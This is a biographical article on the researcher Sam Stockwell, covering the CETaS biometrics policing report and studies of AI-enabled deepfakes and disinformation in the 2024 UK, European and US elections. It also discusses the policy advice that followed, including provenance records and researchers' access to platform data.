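# Sam Stockwell: career and research on AI-enabled influence operations and online harms

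## Education, early research and the move to the Alan Turing Institute

Sam Stockwell is a British security researcher who studies how people use artificial intelligence (AI) to deceive voters, run scams and spread falsehoods during crises. Stockwell works at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a policy research centre in London that belongs to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Stockwell led the centre's studies of AI in the 2024 elections and wrote about them in January 2025 for the security magazine Intersec (Stockwell, 2025). Stockwell was a Research Associate in March 2024, still held that title when the article appeared, and was a Senior Research Associate by February 2026.

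The centre's stated mission is to inform UK security policy through research on emerging technology. In *The Future of Biometric Technology for Policing and Law Enforcement*, Stockwell, Hughes and colleagues (2024) acknowledge funding from the Turing's own Defence and Security Programme and add that the views are theirs alone. Brian Plastow, who oversees police use of biometric data in Scotland, welcomed the study in the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes CETaS report*. Barristers summarised it in 5 Essex Chambers' *Biometrics Bitesize* (2024), part of a monthly bulletin on data protection.

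Stockwell has written for CETaS in at least three formats: research reports, briefing papers and expert analyses. Research reports are large projects, and the one on biometrics combines interviews, a workshop and an opinion survey in more than seventy pages. Briefing papers can follow events more closely, and the centre issued one on AI and elections shortly before the UK general election of July 2024. An expert analysis can be one person's essay, such as *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), which is about election security.

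An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what a population believes or does, often by deception. It is AI-enabled if its organisers use AI to make, spread or present content, which does not imply that AI acted alone. Disinformation is false content spread to deceive, and misinformation is false content spread without that intent. The same item can be both, as when someone forges a recording of a candidate and posts it to deceive people, and a voter who believes it then forwards it.

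A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. The UK government warns in *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials* (2025) that disinformation campaigns increasingly use generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. Fraudsters also use deepfakes called face swaps to get past identity checks. Stockwell and colleagues cite a 704% rise in face swaps during 2023, but the figure comes from iProov, which sells identity checks, so it deserves some caution.

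### Education and first research posts

Stockwell took a BA in Politics at the University of East Anglia and an MA in Conflict, Security and Development Studies at King's College London. The only evidence for either degree is an author note, which a web database of contributors reproduces under *AI Disinformation*, the title of an article Stockwell wrote for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in August 2024. The note gives no years, but it is more credible on the degrees because other sources list the same jobs at RAND and CETaS. Other biographies omit Stockwell's education. Even King's College London listed only Stockwell's current post and research interests when it hosted Stockwell for a discussion of AI and elections in 2024.

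Stockwell's earliest research job on record was at the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank that works on extremism, democracy and foreign policy. Encompass' *Sam Stockwell*, an undated contributor page, describes the work there as a study of the impact of coronavirus on online extremist content, but names no publication. The Society published a report on a closely related subject in May 2020, but Rakib Ehsan, a research fellow there, wrote it, and the acknowledgements do not mention Stockwell. The report still gives an idea of how the Society approached the subject.

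Ehsan (2020), in *Weaponising COVID-19*, looked at two neo-Nazi groups, one British and one American. Ehsan read the British National Socialist Movement's posts on the messaging app Telegram from February to early May 2020. Some blamed Jewish people for spreading the virus or accused them of being pleased about it, and others encouraged infected people to contaminate synagogues. The group's account had only 867 subscribers, and one antisemitic image had drawn 405 views nine days after the group posted it. A study of two groups with a long record of such material can show how extremists exploited the pandemic, but not how much extremist content grew because of it or whether the posts persuaded anyone. Stockwell's later election research faced the same difficulty in inferring the effects of harmful content from its existence.

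Stockwell next worked at RAND Europe, the European arm of RAND and an independent, not-for-profit policy research organisation. According to Encompass, Stockwell was a research assistant in defence, security and infrastructure, with interests in terrorism and counter-terrorism, cybersecurity, emerging technologies in conflict and space security. The author note in the biometrics report lists projects on military workforce issues, human security, UK defence strategy and emerging technologies. Space and counter-terrorism appear only among the interests, so it is unclear how much work Stockwell did on either.

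According to the same note, Stockwell also led several projects that used foresight methods. These included horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new science and technology that might affect the UK Ministry of Defence. Stockwell also used scenario analysis, which works through several plausible futures, to study novel hybrid threats for the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Hybrid threats combine military pressure with other means such as cyberattacks or disinformation. The note gives no titles or results for these projects.

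### Arrival at CETaS

The first dated record of Stockwell at CETaS is the biometrics report of March 2024. Interviews for it began in August 2023, but that does not establish when Stockwell joined. The 2024 author notes give neither a starting date nor a reason for leaving RAND. Megan Hughes, the report's second author, had also worked at RAND Europe, as an analyst leading projects on subjects including disinformation and conspiracy theories in Europe. Hughes later worked with Stockwell on elections.

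Through 2024 Stockwell's biographies described a specialist in online extremism. Those in the biometrics report and from King's College London both mention countering radicalisation and violent extremism. After the July election, Open Forum's *No anarchy in the UK*, a reprint of the article for the Australian institute, still described Stockwell as researching how radical discourse online affects national security. Biometrics fits neither description very well and is closer to the emerging-technology work at RAND.

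### The biometrics report

Biometric systems measure people's bodies or behaviour. Police have long used them for verification, which compares a sample with one stored record to confirm that someone is who they say they are, and for identification, which compares a sample with a whole database to find out who someone is. Identification is harder because every extra comparison is another chance of a false match. AI has added classification systems, which sort people into groups, for example by estimated age or ethnicity, and inferential systems, which guess at emotions or states of mind from signs such as facial expression.

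Stockwell and colleagues argue that the law has not kept up with this change. UK and EU law treat data as biometric only if it identifies a unique person, so a system that guesses a stranger's mood can fall outside the definition. They propose a wider definition that covers all four uses. Some of their interviewees objected that this would group fingerprint matching with technologies that many experts think have no scientific basis. The label might make emotion recognition seem more credible, and its failures might then damage trust in systems that work. The worry is reasonable, and Stockwell and colleagues respond by proposing to regulate each use according to its purpose and risks, with separate treatment for established and untested systems. This meets the objection only if someone does the testing.

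The team reviewed the literature and interviewed 35 people from universities, civil society, government, policing and industry, chosen for their expertise. It sent freedom of information requests to the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, and tested policy options with 12 officials and other experts at a workshop in January 2024. It also surveyed 662 UK adults through Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research. The team explained in the questionnaire what biometric systems are but left out existing law and its gaps, because it wanted to record the attitudes people already had.

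Respondents were more comfortable with biometric systems that identify people than with those that infer what they are thinking. About 60% were comfortable with police using biometrics to identify criminal suspects in crowded areas. The report contrasts this with 29% for inferential systems, but that figure covers only police use to tell whether someone is lying. Comfort was lower for the other inferential uses in the survey, at 10% for tracking the engagement of students or employees and 8% for assessing job interviews. Most respondents wanted to ban those two uses outright, while only 5% wanted to ban the use of biometrics to find suspects in crowds and 81% preferred explicit regulation.

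Of the respondents, 82% were at least somewhat familiar with identification systems but only 16% with inferential ones, so most were judging emotion recognition and similar tools from the survey's short description. Their written comments were still often relevant. Several doubted that lie detection works, and one worried that a system would misread people who do not behave in neurotypical ways.

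Some of the survey's other results are less secure than they look:

| Topic | What the report's summary or discussion states | What the detailed results show |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in public bodies | 79% trust the police and 66% the National Health Service (NHS) | For conventional systems such as fingerprint matching, 76% trust the police and 86% the NHS |
| Differences between nations | 11% in Northern Ireland are comfortable with police and companies sharing data, against 48% in Wales | Northern Ireland had 18 respondents and Wales 25 |
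| Overall optimism | 53% think benefits will outweigh concerns | 42% chose "somewhat outweigh" and 11% "far outweigh" |

The mismatch on trust changes which public body ranks first, but both remain well ahead of employers (42%) and retailers (38%). The national comparison is the weakest result, because 11% of 18 people is two people, too few to support the authors' claim that attitudes vary between the nations. A random sample of 662 has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so the true figure for optimism could be above or below half, though it is still far above the 24% who thought that concerns would outweigh benefits. The sample also included only 18 Black respondents. The authors call for a large survey of minority groups, whose views matter particularly here because facial recognition raises fears of racial profiling.

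The report makes 17 recommendations, many of which address specific gaps. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers, had guidance for live facial recognition but none for retrospective use, where police run recorded images through a database. The report recommends that the College write guidance for this too. It also recommends that the Home Office issue guidance on how long police may keep facial images and voice samples, and that police chiefs set up a public register of the systems forces buy and use. Under its strictest proposal, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, would test systems whose scientific basis experts dispute, and police could not use any that failed to give enough assurance.

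Participants disagreed about whether the UK needed a new act of parliament. Some pointed out that codes of practice are much quicker to write and revise. The authors recommend both updating existing legislation and adding new codes for particular uses. They also borrow from the EU's AI Act, then still in draft, which sorts uses of AI by risk and lets officials amend parts of the list as technology changes. Plastow particularly praised their recommendation that any reform should respect the separate legal frameworks of the devolved administrations. That recommendation does not depend on the limited survey data, since Scotland has its own biometric laws.

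*Looking Forward* (Stockwell and Hughes, 2024) presented the findings to Intersec's readers in April 2024 and gave more space to what police might gain. Gait analysis, which studies how a person walks, could one day indicate a concealed weapon, and software that estimates where someone is looking could help to spot a person scouting a crowded place for an attack. Stockwell and Hughes also argue that deciding not to use a biometric system has ethical consequences, especially if the system protects vulnerable people better than existing tools do. That argument depends heavily on how well the systems work, and they concede that many of these developments remain untested for validity, intrusiveness and effects on human rights. The problem also extends to tools already in use, such as the polygraphs, or lie detectors, with which UK police interview some people arrested on suspicion of child sex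 offences.

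## Three studies of AI in the 2024 elections

In May 2024, two months after the biometrics report, CETaS published the first of three studies of AI in elections, all titled *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. Stockwell led the May and November studies and wrote the September one alone. None of them found good evidence that AI had changed an election result, but all three reported other kinds of harm.

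### May 2024: the threat to the UK general election

*The Threat to the UK General Election* came out about five weeks before the 4 July vote, and Think Digital Partners covered it on 29 May in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024). Stockwell wrote it with Megan Hughes, Phil Swatton and Katie Bishop, according to the citation in That Tech Dive's *AI's Growing Hand in Modern Elections* (2024). The team considered 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were still to come in 2024. In the article *Ticking Time Bomb* (2024), Stockwell and Babuta, the centre's director, put the number with AI-enabled interference at 19.

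The 19 elections are 17% of the 112, but that share probably understates how common interference was, because some of the 112 had not yet happened. The UK seems to have already been among the 19, since *AI Disinformation* compares it with "18 other elections" in the May study. Fake audio of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, dated from October 2023, and TechInformed notes that some of the clips reached 1.5 million views.

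The team looked for effects on the results by comparing them with opinion polls, and found no clear evidence of a significant difference. This test can detect only a large and late effect, because polls often miss by a few points. If a deepfake changed minds early in a campaign, later polls would already include the change.

The study divides threats into three groups. Campaign threats aim to change how people vote or what they think of a candidate or issue. Information threats make it harder for voters to find reliable information and to trust the outcome. Infrastructure threats target election systems and the people who run them, for example through AI-written phishing emails to officials.

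It also sets out a timeline of when each kind of falsehood is likely to appear, which UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election* (2024) summarises. In the months, weeks and hours before polling, people might use AI to smear candidates, falsely claim that one has withdrawn, or run deceptive adverts. While polls are open, deepfakes and fake news articles could confuse voters about how, where and when to vote. Afterwards, the most likely falsehoods are early declarations of victory and claims of fraud. The team drew on recent elections and academic literature, and estimated how much time there would be to intervene at each stage. The July election soon provided a partial test of this forecast.

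### September 2024: the UK and European elections

The UK and France both held early elections in July 2024, a month after the European Parliament election. Stockwell's *Threat Analysis of the 2024 UK and European Elections* covered all three. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that the study found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. The analysis ran through June and July, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

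Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, sent to a House of Commons committee in January 2025, describes the method most fully. CETaS "closely monitored open-source literature" on uses of AI during the UK campaign, and the footnotes for that campaign cite mainly news reports, many from the BBC. The count therefore depends heavily on what journalists had already noticed. The evidence also gives no threshold of views or shares for counting a case as viral. Sixteen is best read as the number of prominent cases that someone had found and confirmed, and far more fakes may have been in circulation.

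Most of the viral material came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. The most serious example was an audio clip in which the Labour politician Wes Streeting seemed to swear at someone who disagreed with him about the war in Gaza. It went viral on X hours before polls opened, much as the timeline had anticipated, and drew more than a million views. The BBC's *This wasn't the social media election everyone expected* traced its spread to a network of left-leaning activists, real people, not bots, who commented on one another's posts to make the clip seem credible.

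Foreign operations also used AI, with limited success. Russian-linked Facebook pages posted xenophobic AI-generated images. In CopyCop, an operation linked to a Russian disinformation network, people used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to reduce support for military aid to Ukraine. Many of the articles still contained the instructions to the chatbot. The articles attracted little engagement, although Russian media influencers passed some of them on to tens of thousands of users. Most bot accounts in the campaign relied on astroturfing, an older tactic of posting thousands of automated comments to make a candidate or policy look popular.

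Stockwell also recorded helpful uses of AI. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used it to decide which claims to check first, and one candidate campaigned through a chatbot, "AI Steve", that collected voters' questions.

### A real candidate mistaken for a fake

One British case involved a false claim about AI rather than AI-generated content. Mark Matlock stood for Reform UK in the south London seat of Clapham and Brixton Hill and came fifth. In a post shared almost 6,000 times, a user suggested that his leaflet photograph looked AI-generated. In a TikTok video with more than 200,000 views, a user asked whether he existed, although Full Fact observed that the user seemed to concede at the end that he did. Matlock had missed the election count with pneumonia, and his absence added to the doubts. He then appeared on television, and the police reportedly confirmed his identity.

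Stockwell argues that exaggerated talk of AI threats helps such conspiracy theories thrive, and points to the abuse Matlock received. Matlock complained of "a lot of nastiness", according to the BBC's *Reform fake candidates conspiracy theories debunked*. He also told another broadcaster that he loved the free advertising.

The case only partly supports Stockwell's argument, because the suspicion had some basis. Matlock said that someone had altered the picture to change his tie and suit. Private Eye, a magazine quoted by Willison, called the image AI-generated and said Matlock had no real photograph of himself in a tie of the party's colour. Reform had also recruited staff members' friends and relatives as candidates at the last minute, and some of its candidates did no campaigning. One election agent told the BBC that he had never met his candidate. Voters had ordinary reasons to wonder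 who these people were, and worry about AI probably made a far-fetched answer easier to believe. The rumour spread widely in the days after the vote, so it is evidence of harm to Matlock and to trust, but not of any effect on the result.

### November 2024: the US election

*Safeguarding Future Elections* appeared shortly after the US presidential election, and UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024) covered it on 13 November, eight days after the vote. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the authors as Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton, Zhang, Hall and Kieran. They reviewed the year's major elections and found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation in the US than elsewhere. The US cases fell into six types:

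| Type | Examples and apparent origin |
|---|---|
| Smears | A video of Kamala Harris making derogatory comments about Donald Trump; another of a Secret Service agent smirking during an attempt to assassinate Trump |
| Bot campaigns | Russian-linked accounts posting about the war in Ukraine; Chinese-linked accounts promoting conspiracy theories about the assassination attempts |
| Real events called fake | A claim that AI had produced Joe Biden's televised address about leaving the race, supposedly because of the president's skin colour |
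| Parody that misleads | A fake Harris video that Elon Musk reposted without a parody label; mostly domestic |
| Fake news outlets | False US news sources from networks with links to Russia and Iran, some with hired actors as presenters |
| Fake endorsements | Taylor Swift and Martin Luther King apparently backing Trump; mostly domestic |

A bot farm is a large group of automated accounts under common control. In one US campaign, the operators used AI-enhanced software to create many fake profiles on X. The profiles could write posts and repost, like and comment on each other's. This goes beyond the astroturfing in the UK because the accounts can imitate a conversation among voters, not just flood one with comments. Chinese-linked accounts also posted polls on campaign issues to collect demographic information about Americans, which could help target later operations.

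The judgement that US volumes were higher is hard to check because Gilbert + Tobin give no US total to compare with the 16 British cases. The US is also much larger than Britain and had a longer campaign, so it would produce more cases even if people there were no more inclined to use AI. Volumes were still moderate compared with other misleading content. In evidence to Parliament, Stockwell contrasts the small amount of AI material across 2024 with false statements by politicians and influencers.

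CETaS also commissioned data tracking to find out how three prominent deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared the Harris parody all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans who had shared misleading content before, and none showed signs of being a bot. The video peaked after Musk reposted it. For the Secret Service video, the top ten included three news providers and a fact-checking organisation, which had correctly reported it as fake but seem to have given it a larger audience. Three videos are too few to generalise from, particularly since CETaS chose them for their prominence, but they show that famous people and news organisations can do more than bots to spread a deepfake.

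### Did AI change any result?

Stockwell told Parliament that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected election results in 2024, mainly because there was little AI material compared with other misleading content and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message. The deepfakes therefore hardened existing divisions without winning over undecided voters.

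The evidence for the second reason is weaker. The tracking data show who spread a video most effectively, but its viewers may have been a more mixed group. Reinforcement can also affect an election, because a fake that makes supporters angrier might lead more of them to vote.

Research on political persuasion supports CETaS more strongly than its own tracking does. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. It also describes an eight-month advertising campaign, aimed at about two million persuadable voters, that had small but detectable effects on turnout. If well-funded campaigns achieve so little, a few dozen viral fakes are unlikely to have swayed a national electorate. Simon and Altay add that false content has to compete for attention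 and that people tend to seek out content that fits their existing views.

Chatbots may be more persuasive than adverts. In experiments that Simon and Altay review, conversations with AI systems changed participants' opinions on subjects from conspiracy theories to vaccination. But the researchers paid the participants, and it is unclear how many voters would choose to have such a conversation. The 2024 evidence is mostly about fake videos, images and posts, so it doesn't show what effect persuasive chatbots would have.

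In one US survey, 48% of respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. This seems to contradict CETaS, but it is poor evidence of an effect because people cannot know how they would have voted otherwise. It does suggest that many Americans thought deepfakes mattered.

A search of public sources also misses whatever people share privately. The BBC's reporter followed the UK campaign through social media accounts for 24 fictional voters and acknowledged that these could not see private group chats. Fakes in such groups would reach journalists, and then CETaS, only if someone passed them on. To test convincingly whether a particular fake affected voting, researchers would have to find out who saw it and compare their votes or turnout with those of similar people who did not. The platforms hold much of the information about exposure, and Stockwell (2025)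 asks in *Lessons Learned* for researchers to have better access to it.

Press accounts differ on how reassuring the result is. Carter's headline reports "no evidence" of an effect in the UK, while a Euractiv article, reprinted in ECCI's *Cyber security ـ AI impacted EU elections* (2024), attributes the lack of conclusive evidence in the US to insufficient data. Euractiv's wording is more accurate for the US and, to some extent, for the UK. It is very unlikely that 16 viral cases decided the British election, which Labour won by a huge majority, but that does not rule out an effect in individual seats. Streeting held Ilford North by only 528 votes, and the activists who spread the fake audio urged people to share it because he could lose. Nobody has shown that the clip lost him votes, but comparing national results with national polls could not have detected such an effect. In his evidence,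 Stockwell also describes smaller contests as more vulnerable, since voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

### Confusion, harassment and sexual deepfakes

Some of the harms Stockwell reports do not depend on changing anyone's vote. In the UK, online harassment of the people in the fakes rose sharply, and some users could not tell whether election material was authentic. Comments under a post are unreliable evidence of such confusion. Under the Streeting audio, one account asked "Is this real???????" and another replied that it was, but the BBC found both belonged to the network promoting the fake. Better evidence came from real users who told the BBC's reporter they did not know what to trust, and from Streeting, who said another politician had at first believed the clip.

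Surveys suggest the uncertainty is widespread. *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found that only one person in ten was confident of spotting a deepfake. Low confidence does not necessarily mean lost trust, and some caution about online video is sensible. Caution becomes harmful when people dismiss authentic material, as some Americans did with Biden's address.

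Sexual deepfakes of female politicians are the most clearly documented harm. Firstpost reports that during the campaign, Channel 4 News found more than 400 digitally altered images of over 30 British politicians on a sexually explicit website. Many of the politicians said they felt distressed or sick. Such images can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows they are fake, so a low count of viral disinformation is little guide to the extent of this abuse. Stockwell warns that more such cases may discourage women from standing for election. This prediction is reasonable, but he doesn't identify anyone who decided against standing.

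### Other counts and later evidence

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion about 2024 using a different method. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they examined every case in a worldwide database kept by the magazine WIRED and found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78. They estimated that making something similar to any of the others without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of US election misinformation in which "cheap fakes", made by simple editing or by taking footage out of context, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

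Kapoor and Narayanan's argument goes further than Stockwell's. If people seek out falsehoods that fit their views, and such falsehoods were always easy to make, AI adds little and restricting it will achieve little. CETaS agrees that people seek out such falsehoods, but still sees a danger in making them easier to produce, because ordinary users can now do what once took money or skill. These views can both be right. The Streeting activists could have hired an impersonator, but AI makes it easier for many more people to try. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that their database may have missed many cases, a weakness the CETaS counts share.

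In *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, recorded 215 incidents, with at least one in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. CETaS had found interference in 17% of elections, but it counted only interference and stopped in May, whereas IPIE set out to capture every reported political use of generative AI over the whole year. Candidates and parties were behind a quarter of IPIE's incidents. The panel classed 69% of the incidents as harmful based on how reports had portrayed them, and it accepts that the effect on any particular election remains difficult to measure.

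Later evidence suggests that political deepfakes became more common in the UK after 2024. Smith and Maitland (2025), in *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK's Prime Minister and Government*, identified 73 accounts that had posted thousands of fake videos of Starmer, apparently to make money from views. Some videos drew more than 500,000 views. The Independent's *UK faces 'democratic emergency' as 16 million see political deepfakes online* (2026) reported a poll for the think tank Demos in which 30% of UK adults said they had encountered political deepfakes or AI-generated content before the May 2026 local elections. The poll relies on people recognising such content, which few feel able to do, and it includes material that may have been harmless. Neither source measures effects on votes, but they weaken one of Stockwell's two reasons for expecting little effect, because AI-made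 political content is no longer scarce in the UK.

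## Advice to government and regulators on protecting elections

Stockwell and co-authors thought confusion and harassment justified action even though no fake had been shown to change an election result. They first recommended steps regulators could take within weeks, then changes in the law.

### A late call on Ofcom and the Electoral Commission

In May 2024 Stockwell and his colleagues urged Ofcom and the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and party finance, to write guidelines on how parties should use AI in campaigns, seek voluntary agreements with the parties and require clear labels on AI-generated election material. In LBC's *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says* (2024), a Press Association report, Stockwell complained that parties were already campaigning with "no clear guidance or expectations" for preventing deceptive uses of AI.

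Think Digital Partners lists several smaller requests. The two regulators would work with the Independent Press Standards Organisation, which handles complaints about newspapers, on guidance for reporting content that is or might be AI-generated. The Electoral Commission would warn voters of false claims about when and where to vote. The government's Defending Democracy Taskforce and Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit would run exercises with local election officials, the media and social media companies, using simulated deepfakes of candidates. The Taskforce would also keep a live collection of AI-generated election material so that officials could study trends.

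With five weeks left, officials could have run the exercises and informed voters. Compulsory labels were less realistic because Parliament was about to dissolve and could not pass a law in time. Agreements with parties would have missed most of the viral material that followed, which came from members of the public. The press guidance was better suited to what happened, since the fake Streeting audio spread just before polls opened, when journalists had little time to decide how to cover it.

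### The four action areas

The November 2024 report organises its advice around the content life cycle, the stages through which online content passes as people make it, spread it and take it in. Three of its action areas match those stages, and the fourth concerns society's general ability to expose deception. Stockwell gives examples for each in Intersec:

| Action area | Aim | One proposed measure |
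|---|---|---|
| Curtail generation | Make deceptive content harder or riskier to create | The government and other sectors automatically embed provenance records in their own digital content |
| Constrain dissemination | Reduce how far it spreads | The government coordinates benchmarks for deepfake detection tools |
| Counteract engagement | Change how people encounter it | IPSO revises its guidance on reporting major incidents to cover viral disinformation |
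| Empower society | Help outsiders expose it | Platforms must give trusted researchers data on identified disinformation campaigns |

The scheme usefully shows that no single body can do everything, but its categories are loosely defined. Provenance records appear under generation, although they mainly help viewers recognise authentic material and do not stop anyone from making a fake.

Stockwell pressed hardest for access to platform data. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the report calls for legislation because platforms had been reducing outsiders' access. Marianna Spring, the BBC reporter who ran the fictional voters' accounts, later gave MPs the example of CrowdTangle, a tool that showed what people were sharing and why, which Facebook acquired and then shut down (Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

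The proposal covers only campaigns that someone has already identified, so it would help researchers trace known deepfakes but not find undetected ones.

UK law already prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the CETaS report wanted to extend this to disinformation more broadly, including falsehoods about a party's policies. Stockwell's own article recommends only a review of defamation, privacy and electoral laws. A review seems wiser, because under the wider offence courts might have to rule on disputed claims about taxes or immigration in the middle of a campaign. CETaS was cautious about the effect on free speech of broad deepfake bans such as those in Singapore, South Korea and Brazil, and the same concern applies to the wider offence.

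CETaS also recommended a committee of senior officials, modelled on a Canadian protocol, that would tell the public about serious disinformation during an election. CETaS wanted a high threshold for warnings because a warning can itself influence voters. Phoebe Arnold of Full Fact told MPs in May 2026 that she did not think Canada had ever used its protocol. The protocol therefore offers little evidence about how voters would react to a warning.

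CETaS proposed compulsory school lessons in digital literacy and critical thinking, similar to Finland's. Carter reports in *Researchers Urge for Safeguards Against Future AI Election Threats* that very few people had used existing resources of this kind. That is a good argument for compulsory lessons, but most voters left school long ago, and CETaS offered them only voluntary materials.

### The evidence of January 2025

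On 24 January 2025 Stockwell sent written evidence to the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which was reviewing the 2024 general election. Much electoral law predates AI, so Stockwell asked the Ministry of Justice to examine whether it could still deter AI-enabled deception. Ofcom and the Electoral Commission both had duties in this area, but it was unclear whether they had the powers, resources and strategies to deal with a serious attack. Stockwell also asked a risk team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to work with them to find any gaps.

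Stockwell's third proposal was to amend section 54 of the Elections Act 2022 so that edited adverts would carry a provenance record showing who had edited them and how. The Act requires an imprint on online campaign material, a notice that identifies who is promoting it, but campaigners do not have to disclose that they have edited the material, whether with generative AI or ordinary software.

Stockwell also listed ways AI could help elections, starting with prioritising claims for fact-checkers. Full Fact later told MPs that its tools had analysed more than 136 million words during the 2024 campaign and that it had produced about 217 verdicts. Climate campaigners had openly used deepfakes to draw attention to the lack of environmental questions in election debates.

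Other benefits were still predictions. AI might summarise manifestos, translate candidates' answers, proofread ballot materials alongside human reviewers or help officials understand why they had rejected voters' applications. Small parties might use it to produce cheap adverts for particular groups of voters. Similar targeting can also spread disinformation. Stockwell told MPs in 2026 that Russian-linked networks were tailoring fake news articles to different audiences.

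### How provenance records work and fail

A provenance record is information attached to a file about its origin and history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a widely used standard for these records. A camera or editing program that follows the standard records facts such as the time, the tool and the changes made. It also calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents, and signs the facts and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. A viewer's software then checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If someone has altered the contents without updating the record, the two hashes will differ.

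The record is easy to lose because it usually travels as metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file, which platforms can strip out when they compress an upload. A screenshot creates a new file without the record. A picture with no record may therefore still be genuine. Someone can also sign a staged or misleading video, so a valid record does not show that the content is truthful. F5, which sells security products, also argues in *Three ways AI can hack the US election* that C2PA may not be enough to protect voters.

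Stockwell's amendment has two further problems. Campaigners crop or brighten almost every picture they publish, so unless the law set a threshold, nearly every advert would carry a record of edits and voters might stop checking them. The rule would also affect only campaigners who comply. It would not have affected the activists behind the Streeting audio or the Russian-linked pages, and someone who wants to deceive can choose software that writes no record. It could have helped in a case like Mark Matlock's by showing that someone had changed the candidate's tie and suit in a real photograph. But it would have helped only online, because a printed leaflet carries no metadata.

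By May 2026 Stockwell was placing more responsibility on platforms. When MPs asked how to protect elections, Stockwell said platforms should show where content came from and how it was made "at the point of content upload". A platform that reads a file's record of origin at upload can display that information before compression destroys the record. This would not help with files that arrive without one. Stockwell also described a chatbot on LINE, a platform popular in Taiwan. Users could send it doubtful claims, and it gave them a range of sources to check so they could decide for themselves.

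### The Australian panel

Australia was due to hold a federal election in 2025. In *Safeguarding Australian Elections* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) announced a panel with CETaS on AI-enabled disinformation. Stockwell was to speak alongside Kate Seward of Microsoft and Antonio Spinelli of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. They would use the November report's findings, including those on the US election, to suggest safeguards for the Australian vote.

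Gilbert + Tobin thought that Australia had few, if any, of the protections CETaS recommended, but Australian politicians were already considering some of them. In the Parliament of Australia's *Interim report* (2024), published in October, a committee recommended voluntary codes on watermarks and credentials for AI-generated content before the election. It also recommended a review of stronger options, including a ban on political deepfakes during election periods. The interim report came out a month before the CETaS report and three months before ASPI announced the panel, so neither can have prompted it.

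### What officials had done by late 2026

The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee took written evidence from Stockwell, but not oral evidence. It heard from the Electoral Commission, Royal Mail, election administrators and a minister, and published its *Review of the 2024 general election* in July 2025. Local Government Lawyer's *MPs call for consolidation of electoral law* describes recommendations on vote counting, postal votes, voter ID and bringing scattered electoral laws together, but none on AI. Consolidation would make the law easier to use, but would not settle whether it covers deepfakes. It had not happened by November 2026, when PoliticsHome's *Our outdated and fragmented electoral law must be consolidated* repeated the demand.

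Organisations outside government cited CETaS more clearly. St George's House (2024), which hosts discussions at Windsor Castle, used the May study as a "key reference" for a consultation on AI and elections, where participants agreed that the risk required immediate action. However, the consultation summary says CETaS had found no current sign of AI interference in British elections, which is hard to reconcile with the study's count of 19 affected elections, apparently including the UK's. BCS, the professional body for computing, cited the September study in a submission to the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs examining the security of candidates and elections. Both organisations used Stockwell's research as evidence of a threat, which is different from adopting its recommendations.

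Official proposals often resembled the advice without any clear sign that it had influenced them:

- In July 2025 a parliamentary committee urged compulsory watermarks and labels on AI-generated media, as Figueiredo (2025), in *UK platforms face call from lawmakers for expanded misinformation duties*, reported.
- The Speaker's Conference called that year for a review of electoral law on disinformation, according to Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill*. This is close to what Stockwell had asked of the Ministry of Justice.
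- The government planned to extend digital imprints to unregistered campaigners and to make them name any affiliated party. That would tell voters more about who was behind an advert, but nothing about how anyone had edited it.

The Electoral Commission took the most practical action. During the May 2026 local elections it ran a pilot to detect deepfakes, which Stockwell told MPs had found 10 concerning examples among 900,000 posts. The figure is consistent with the low volumes of 2024, although it excludes any deepfakes the system missed. In October the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said it was developing a system to notify candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). CETaS had asked for common tests of such detectors, which would be useful here because wrongly flagging a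 genuine video could also do damage. Rangarajan cited a fake video of the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, a tactic that the May 2024 study had anticipated. He believed that a similar video would change many votes in Britain, although Connolly won her election.

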